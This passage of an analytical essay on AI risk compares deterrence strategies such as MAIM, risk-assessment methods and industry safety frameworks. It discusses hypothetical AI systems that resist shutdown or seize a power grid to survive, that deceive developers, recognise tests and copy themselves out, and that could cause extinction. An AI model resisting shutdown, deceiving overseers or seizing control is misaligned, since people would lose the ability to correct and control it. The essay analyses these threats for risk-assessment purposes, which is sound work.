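Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics have judged MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so a second-strike capability isn't essential, and that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption. In the terms used earlier, it is mostly prevention, because the attacker fears what its rival will be able to do later.

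This is a fair answer to the comparison with nuclear retaliation, but it makes the comparison somewhat less reassuring. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, while MAIM may require states to attack repeatedly, and each attack gives the victim a reason to respond.

They do offer a threshold, which they call an intelligence recursion, where AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. They say most projections suggest this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had objected that it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that inspections could then support an earlier limit. They also argue that limits don't have to be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke a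 nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

On Rehman's objection, they say that threats can influence a state even if they don't stop it. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. In the example above, carrying on stops being worthwhile if protection raises the project's cost from 10 to more than 20 without reducing the chance of successful sabotage. But if the protection lowers that chance from 80% to 50%, the project is worth spending up to 50 on, and the state continues.

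The broadest argument in MAIM's defense is that critics blame it for dangers that come from the race itself. On this view, states would fear a rival's superintelligence and might attack even without MAIM, so agreed steps and inspections are better than improvising. The argument is persuasive about inspections but less so about accepting sabotage as normal, which could make governments readier to attack on weak evidence.

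### How likely is it?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, using China and the United States as the example. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expected this, would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

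The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. That doesn't have to mean a major war, because the United States might just continue its work in better-protected data centres. But the more dangerous outcome is close in likelihood to the peaceful one. Delaney lists possible attacks ranging from hacking and hired saboteurs to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the country to destroy its electronics. He thinks the more extreme ones are much less likely.

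Part of the disagreement is about whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state to control such an AI would dominate everyone else, leaving its rivals without a second strike. Delaney doubts that even early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon. Air-gapped computers are hard to hack, and dozens of warheads might survive. If rivals remain able to retaliate, a state that falls behind is in less danger and has less reason to start a war over a data centre. But if AI makes that ability doubtful, it could bring back the fear of a first strike that nuclear submarines were supposed to remove.

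### An alternative to sabotage in 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that states may have selfish reasons to stop developing superintelligence. Suppose a state values a moratorium at 40. If it secretly breaks the moratorium, it gains 100 if it keeps control of the technology and loses 1,000 if it doesn't, which happens with probability q. The state keeps the moratorium if 100(1 − q) − 1,000q is less than 40, which is true when q is above about 5.5%. The danger of the technology itself deters the state, so no threat of sabotage is necessary.

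But the state has to believe the danger is that large and expect its rival to stop too. If the rival races ahead anyway, everyone faces the danger and stopping may achieve little. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds signs that states are raising their estimates of the harm from losing control, which would make a moratorium more attractive. It also says that states still lack good ways to verify one.

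Sabotage and a moratorium both become harder during another crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a confrontation over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney draws the connection in the other direction, arguing that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. According to Reuters, Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but such a general statement gives neither country a way to check what the other is building.

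## How risk assessments treat indifferent and hostile agents

A government deciding how many missiles it needs has to judge what its rivals could do and what they would want to do. Intentions are harder to judge, and people who assess AI systems have even less evidence about them. If they look only for hostility, they can miss an agent that isn't hostile but would do enormous harm to protect itself.

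### Three ways to score the same agent

Security analysts traditionally combine capability with intent. The political scientist J. David Singer (1958) put this into a formula in *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent.

When a risk assessment multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either one is zero. Britain has enough nuclear weapons to destroy many American cities, but American planners don't prepare for a British attack because they are confident that Britain doesn't want to attack.

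Safety engineers mostly deal with things that have no intentions, such as bridges and reactors. They treat possible harms as hazards and multiply the probability of each by its severity. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick (1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

Strategic analysts ask what an agent would do given its incentives, as in the games in earlier sections.

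Suppose an indifferent AI system runs a country's power grid, and there is a 20% chance that the operators will decide to shut the system down this year. The system could try to prevent shutdown by seizing the grid. The attempt would have a 90% chance of success, and success would do 1,000 units of harm to everyone else. Failure would do no harm but would lead to shutdown. As before, survival is worth 100 units to the system, and acting lowers its payoff by 0.5 units.

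A security analyst who reads "intent" as hostility scores the system's intent as zero, so the risk is 0.9 × 0 × 1,000 = 0.

A safety analyst might start from the record of similar systems. Suppose they have run for a total of 50 years without such an incident. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate a probability from a clean record, gives a 1 in 52 chance of an incident in the next year. Multiplying that chance by 1,000 gives a risk of about 19.

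A strategic analyst's estimate of the risk depends on what the operators do. If they would give warning, the system does best to wait and act only if they move against it, which gives it a 98% chance of surviving the year. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 180. If they would give no warning, the system has an 80% chance of surviving if it waits and a 90% chance if it seizes the grid now. Those ten extra points are worth 10 to it, and it loses only 0.5 by acting, so it acts at once and the risk is 900. If shutdown no longer threatens anything it values, it has no reason to act and the risk is zero.

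The table compares it with an equally capable but strongly hostile agent (w = −0.05, where w is the weight an agent gives to others).

| Method | Hostile agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Security analysis | 900 | 0 |
| Safety analysis | 19 | 19 |
| Strategic analysis, shutdown with warning | 900 | 180 |
| Strategic analysis, shutdown without warning | 900 | 900 |
| Strategic analysis, no threat of shutdown | 900 | 0 |

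The security analyst can fix the formula by defining intent as willingness to take the harmful action, whatever the reason. With an intent of 0.2, the formula also gives 180. But intent is an input to the formula, so the analyst needs strategic analysis to find out why it is 0.2 and why it rises to 1 when the operators plan a secret shutdown.

The opposite mistake is to assume that every agent capable of harm is hostile. This avoids rating the risk from an indifferent agent as zero. But a state that treats every armed neighbour as an enemy gives its neighbours a reason to arm, a problem known as the security dilemma.

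Safety analysis has the advantage of not requiring a theory of the agent's motives. Its weakness is that an agent, unlike a bridge, can react to what people do. In the example, the safety analyst's estimate stays at 19 even if the operators' plans have just raised the real risk to 900. Louis Anthony Cox (2008) made a similar objection to the formulas that American officials used for terrorism, since attackers choose their targets partly based on the defences.

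Strategic analysis can also fail badly, because it depends on knowing what the agent wants and believes. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because the move seemed too risky for the Soviets, but the missiles were already on their way. An analyst who is unsure about an agent's motives should therefore calculate the risk under several possible motives, not just the most likely one.

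### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count as extinction.

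They examined three methods.

**Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and spread out to target directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out.

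Some industrial greenhouse gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual production of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. RAND researchers accepted this as a true extinction threat, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

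Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed with any of these methods:

- an objective to cause extinction;
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four requirements were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four, perhaps unintentionally. He doesn't think this justifies stopping AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve monitoring for pandemics, which would help whatever the source of the threat.

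### Does extinction require an objective?

An agent that only wants to protect itself can still meet the first requirement. A superintelligence with no hostility toward people might decide to kill everyone because people could build a rival to it. It would then have an objective to cause extinction, as a means of staying safe.

Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which has influenced the laws of many American states, killing someone is murder if the killer acts on purpose or knows that the act will almost certainly kill. A reckless killing is also murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Under this standard, an agent that knowingly let everyone die to protect itself could not use its lack of hostility as a defense.

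The RAND researchers thought that nobody could unintentionally release enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction, because the culprit would have to hide the operation from human observers. This is convincing only while people can still intervene. An AI that already controlled the world's industry would have no need to hide, and it could overheat the planet as a side effect of growth, as in Soares's argument. It could then cause extinction without intending to and without being able to deceive people.

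The researchers have a stronger argument about the survivors of an attack. Suppose a few hundred thousand people remain, scattered and without electricity, and they add one in a million to the AI's chance of being destroyed. Removing them is worth 0.0001 to an agent that values its survival at 100, so an indifferent agent wouldn't give up 0.5 to hunt them down, though a hostile agent might. An indifferent agent that looked far enough ahead could still worry about the survivors' descendants, but fear alone gives an agent a much stronger reason to cripple humanity than to kill every survivor.

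An AI that puts its own survival first has reason not to kill people until it no longer needs them to run its power stations. An agent that hated people enough to die with them might not wait, though it would probably fail to kill everyone.

Having four requirements doesn't necessarily make extinction very unlikely. If each had an independent 10% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 10,000. But an AI that can run its own power stations can probably control other machines too. If meeting the first requirement raised the chance of meeting each of the others to 50%, that chance would be about 1 in 80. The RAND study doesn't give such probabilities, so readers can't calculate the size of the risk from its list of requirements.

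RAND's findings on individual methods may understate the danger. According to The Sociable, the researchers pointed out that a capable adversary might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on places a pandemic had spared. They also said a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### A lower bar

A month after the study came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns about such dangers, replied that RAND had set the bar too high. It argued that conquerors rarely kill everybody, and instead show enough strength to convince people that resistance is useless. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million. After taking control, an AI could cause extinction by any method, over any length of time, if it wanted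 to.

The Observatory also objected that a superintelligence could use methods other than the three RAND examined, such as manipulating people through the media or stealing money to hire them.

The argument is right about the bar, but Rotterdam is a poor guide to how low it is. By the time the Dutch surrendered, German troops had been fighting inside the Netherlands for four days and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The Blitz killed roughly 43,000 civilians in Britain, about seven times the share of the national population killed in Rotterdam. Britain fought on because it could still defend itself. Whether people give up depends much more on whether they see any hope than on how many have died. An AI with an overwhelming advantage might need to kill very few people, while one only slightly stronger than its opponents might kill a great many and still lose.

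The Dutch also regained their freedom after five years, because Germany's enemies defeated it. A loss of control can be existential only if it is permanent. Uuk and colleagues describe a classification by Charlotte Stix and colleagues that sorts loss of control by its severity and how hard it is to end. "Deviation" is mild and easily stopped, "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can end it, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. Only strict loss of control could be an existential catastrophe. If a rogue system caused a month of blackouts before engineers shut it down, that would be a bounded loss of control.

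If humans permanently lost control to an AI, though, RAND's doubts that a single attack could kill everyone would no longer be very reassuring. Suppose the AI had a 0.1% chance each century of finding a use for the Earth incompatible with human life. Over 1,000 centuries, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 63%.

RAND and its critics are therefore partly answering different questions. RAND's findings give good reason to doubt that an AI could easily kill everyone while people could still resist. But they provide little evidence about whether people could permanently lose power, which also counts as an existential catastrophe.

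The Observatory goes too far when it says that the existential risk is plainly present once AI is capable enough to take control, whether because of its own goals or because of whoever directs it. That rule is sensible for deciding when to start worrying, but it treats every sufficiently powerful system alike, even one whose developer had made it care about people.

### Who would destroy the world?

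In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks mainly by outcome, but he listed deliberate misuse of a technology separately from accidents with it. One of his examples is a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This example doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the machine acted deliberately but its builders had made a mistake.

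Émile Torres argued in *Agential Risks* (2016) that writers on existential risk had studied dangerous technologies closely and neglected the agents who might use them. Torres distinguished catastrophes caused by "terror" from those caused by "error". *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018) concentrates on the first kind. It asks who would destroy the world if they had the means, and finds four main groups:

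- religious believers who think that the world must end before a better one can begin;
- people who conclude on moral grounds that extinction would be best, for example because it would end all suffering;
- radical environmentalists who want to save the rest of nature from humans;
- people with a personal grievance, such as some of those who commit mass shootings.

Most of these people aren't hostile in the sense used here. Someone who wants to end all suffering gives others' welfare great weight but draws a terrible conclusion from it. Only the last group clearly values the harm itself. So an analyst who tested for hostility would miss much of Torres's list as well as the indifferent agents. Torres's question would also miss many indifferent agents, because they don't want to destroy the world and would do it only if it protected them or served some other goal.

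In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann used "malevolent" for people with high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism, and gave Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. They were more worried about disciplined people with these traits, who know how to get power and can end up in government, than about impulsive ones, who tend to end up in prison. They suggested developing tests for malevolence that people can't easily cheat.

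Sadism is hostility, but psychopathy is mostly a lack of concern for others, which is closer to indifference. A test for all these traits would catch some leaders who would sacrifice millions of people to stay in office but not enjoy doing so. It would miss a fairly normal leader who faced execution after losing a war, and Goemans's evidence suggests a leader's situation can matter a great deal.

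### Rarer, worse and harder to buy off

Hostile agents are probably rarer than indifferent ones. An unfinished task is enough to give an AI system a reason to protect itself, but hostility has to come from a more specific cause. Extremely few people want everyone dead.

Even rare hostile agents matter if a technology is widely available. Suppose one person in a million would end the world if they could. If 10,000 people have the means, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them would do it. If 10 million have the means, it is almost certain. AI systems are different because thousands of copies of the same model share whatever attitudes it learned, so hostility could be very unlikely overall and still appear in every copy at once.

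Hostile agents are also worse than indifferent ones because they have a reason to kill any survivors or stop them from recovering. They might even keep people alive to make them suffer, which could be worse than extinction.

Indifferent and hostile agents also respond very differently to an offer. In the decision rule from the first section, suppose an agent gains 2 in added safety from a harmful step and loses 0.5 by taking it. The table shows how much people would have to offer the agent to make it refrain. The hostile agent is only very slightly hostile, with a weight of w = −0.001.

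| Harm to others | Indifferent agent | Hostile agent | Indifferent agent, threat removed | Hostile agent, threat removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 1,001.5 | 0 | 999.5 |

The indifferent agent's price doesn't depend on how much harm it could do. People could buy their safety from it very cheaply, or remove the threat and pay nothing. The hostile agent's price rises with the harm, so when everyone's life is at stake, people may have nothing valuable enough to offer. It also dislikes any deal to the extent that the deal makes other people better off. (Like concern for others, though, hostility may level off when the harm is very large.)

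Paying an indifferent agent can backfire, because it may learn to make threats to get paid. Removing whatever threatens the agent is better in this respect than offering a ransom. People can also bargain with some hostile agents. For example, an agent may want to hurt only those who have wronged it, and people can sometimes avoid provoking it or make amends.

Hostile agents can be less likely than indifferent ones but more dangerous, so the two can contribute about the same risk. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the first superintelligence is hostile, and a hostile one would cause an existential catastrophe 80% of the time, hostility contributes 0.8 percentage points to the risk. If there is a 20% chance that it is indifferent, and an indifferent one would cause such a catastrophe 5% of the time, indifference contributes 1 percentage point. In this example, an assessment that counted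 only hostile agents would leave out more than half the total risk.

### What current AI frameworks count

People who assess AI systems have mostly replaced intent with "propensity", meaning a system's tendency to behave in a certain way. An assessor can observe a tendency without knowing the motive behind it, so an indifferent system can still be rated as a risk.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce. They discuss three factors that would have to be present for a loss of control:

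- **Capability.** The system would need to be able to plan over long periods, evade oversight and stop people from regaining control.
- **Propensity.** It would need a tendency to use these abilities in harmful ways.
- **Environment.** People would have to deploy it where it had, or could get, enough access to do harm.

The three factors resemble capability times intent with opportunity added, but the second factor doesn't require hostility. Bengio and colleagues call a system "misaligned" if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. They mention resisting shutdown as one thing such a system might do to keep pursuing its goal. They don't use self-preservation as a separate category, but they do discuss "persistence", the ability to keep operating when people try to shut a system down. They treat human intent separately, as when somebody directs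 an AI to undermine control. That person might be malicious, or might believe that AI systems deserve fewer restrictions.

In February 2026, they judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement may already be out of date. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, AI safety experts told Nolan that OpenAI's models might have crossed one of the company's own risk thresholds (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*).

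The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide that helps developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, including loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must consider more than a model's capabilities. The code lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as possible sources of risk. The propensities include power-seeking, harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals, and "lawlessness", which comes close to a legal description of indifference because it covers acting without reasonable regard for others' legally protected interests.

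Neither list includes self-preservation, but the definition of loss of control covers its most obvious result. The list of other sources of risk includes motivation, but only that of malicious people who might misuse a model. Under the code, companies should also guard against a model copying itself out of their systems, as part of their protection against disloyal insiders. A company can take that precaution without deciding whether the model would copy itself out of malice or to avoid deletion.

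Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for goal-directed action and subterfuge. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, assuming that something had directed it towards that goal "either deliberately or inadvertently". So a system can cross it without wanting to harm anyone. Anthropic expects the developer of such a system to show that it won't commit this sabotage, using evidence about its abilities and tendencies. The threshold does not mention self-preservation, although a system might commit sabotage to protect itself.

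In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its case partly on finding no coherent dangerous goals in its models and only limited misalignment that depended on context. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the next report, Anthropic then rated the risk from misaligned systems in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low".

OpenAI relies more on capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which models could become dangerous: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that could carry out a devastating cyberattack counts as dangerous whether it is hostile, indifferent or obedient. The framework leaves some related abilities, such as self-replication and undermining safeguards, for further research. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new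 legal requirements. The new framework has tiers for the same four risks as the EU code, including loss of control, but OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds. An earlier version included levels of "instrumental reasoning", which a model reaches when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that developers can't rule out its undermining human control. The September 2025 version covers in more detail cases where a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down. This includes the behaviour that self-preservation would produce, but the thresholds depend on what a model could do, so a model can reach them without showing any wish to survive.

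| Framework | Capability | Tendency | Intent | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only of people who direct an AI | Appears as resisting shutdown |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Yes | Yes | Only of people who misuse a model | Covered by loss of control and power-seeking |
| Anthropic | Yes, with access | Yes, as evidence of safety | Not required | Covered by sabotage |
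| OpenAI | Yes, mainly | Much less | Not required | Not a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, mainly | Much less | Not required | Appears as interfering with shutdown |

Two reports on loss of control name self-preservation as a warning sign. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists "self-preserving behavior", which it defines as actions to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists it too. RAND's study of extinction, by contrast, requires that a machine have the objective of causing extinction. An emergency planner who used only that study would look for a machine that wanted people dead and might not watch for one that resisted being turned off.

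Naming self-protection separately would have some practical value. Power-seeking, resistance to changes in goals and resistance to shutdown can each occur without the others, as they did in the tests described earlier, so a developer who measured only one could miss the rest. But the name can suggest a survival instinct that the system doesn't have.

### A low average can hide a dangerous agent

Frameworks that rely on capability will rarely miss a dangerous indifferent agent, but they also flag harmless ones. They become less useful as more systems cross the capability thresholds, because developers must then show that a capable system is safe, which requires evidence about its tendencies.

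A system's tendency to resist its operators can vary with the situation, though. Suppose it resists in 0.1% of ordinary situations, but in 50% of those where it faces permanent deletion and could prevent it. If only one situation in 1,000 is of the second kind, the average rate of resistance is 0.15%, which looks only slightly worse than 0.1%. Yet a third of all the resistance occurs in the rare situations, where it would matter most. An assessor who tests situations in proportion to how often they occur could run hundreds of tests without encountering one of the rare ones.

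A test can deliberately create those situations, but the system may recognise the test. Apollo Research argues that methods based on capabilities and tendencies are not yet mature enough for governments to rely on. It proposes looking instead at factors outside the system, such as where people deploy it, what tools it can use and what they permit it to do. An operator can check whether a system has access to the power grid without knowing whether the system would try to seize control of it. This would have helped in the example at the start of the section, where the system's access was easy to see but its motives were hard to establish.

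Limiting an AI system's access protects people less once they depend on the system. If only an AI can run the power grid well enough, taking away its access is itself dangerous, and operators may delay doing so. Removing access would also threaten the system with something close to shutdown, so operators would still need to know how it might react.

Uuk and colleagues add that regulators shouldn't expect the same kind of proof for every risk. It is easier to show that a model can help someone make a weapon than that it would deceive its developers for months to avoid replacement. Evidence for the risk of deception may therefore look weaker even if the danger is just as great. Some of the worst incidents might also be impossible to detect or reverse after deployment.
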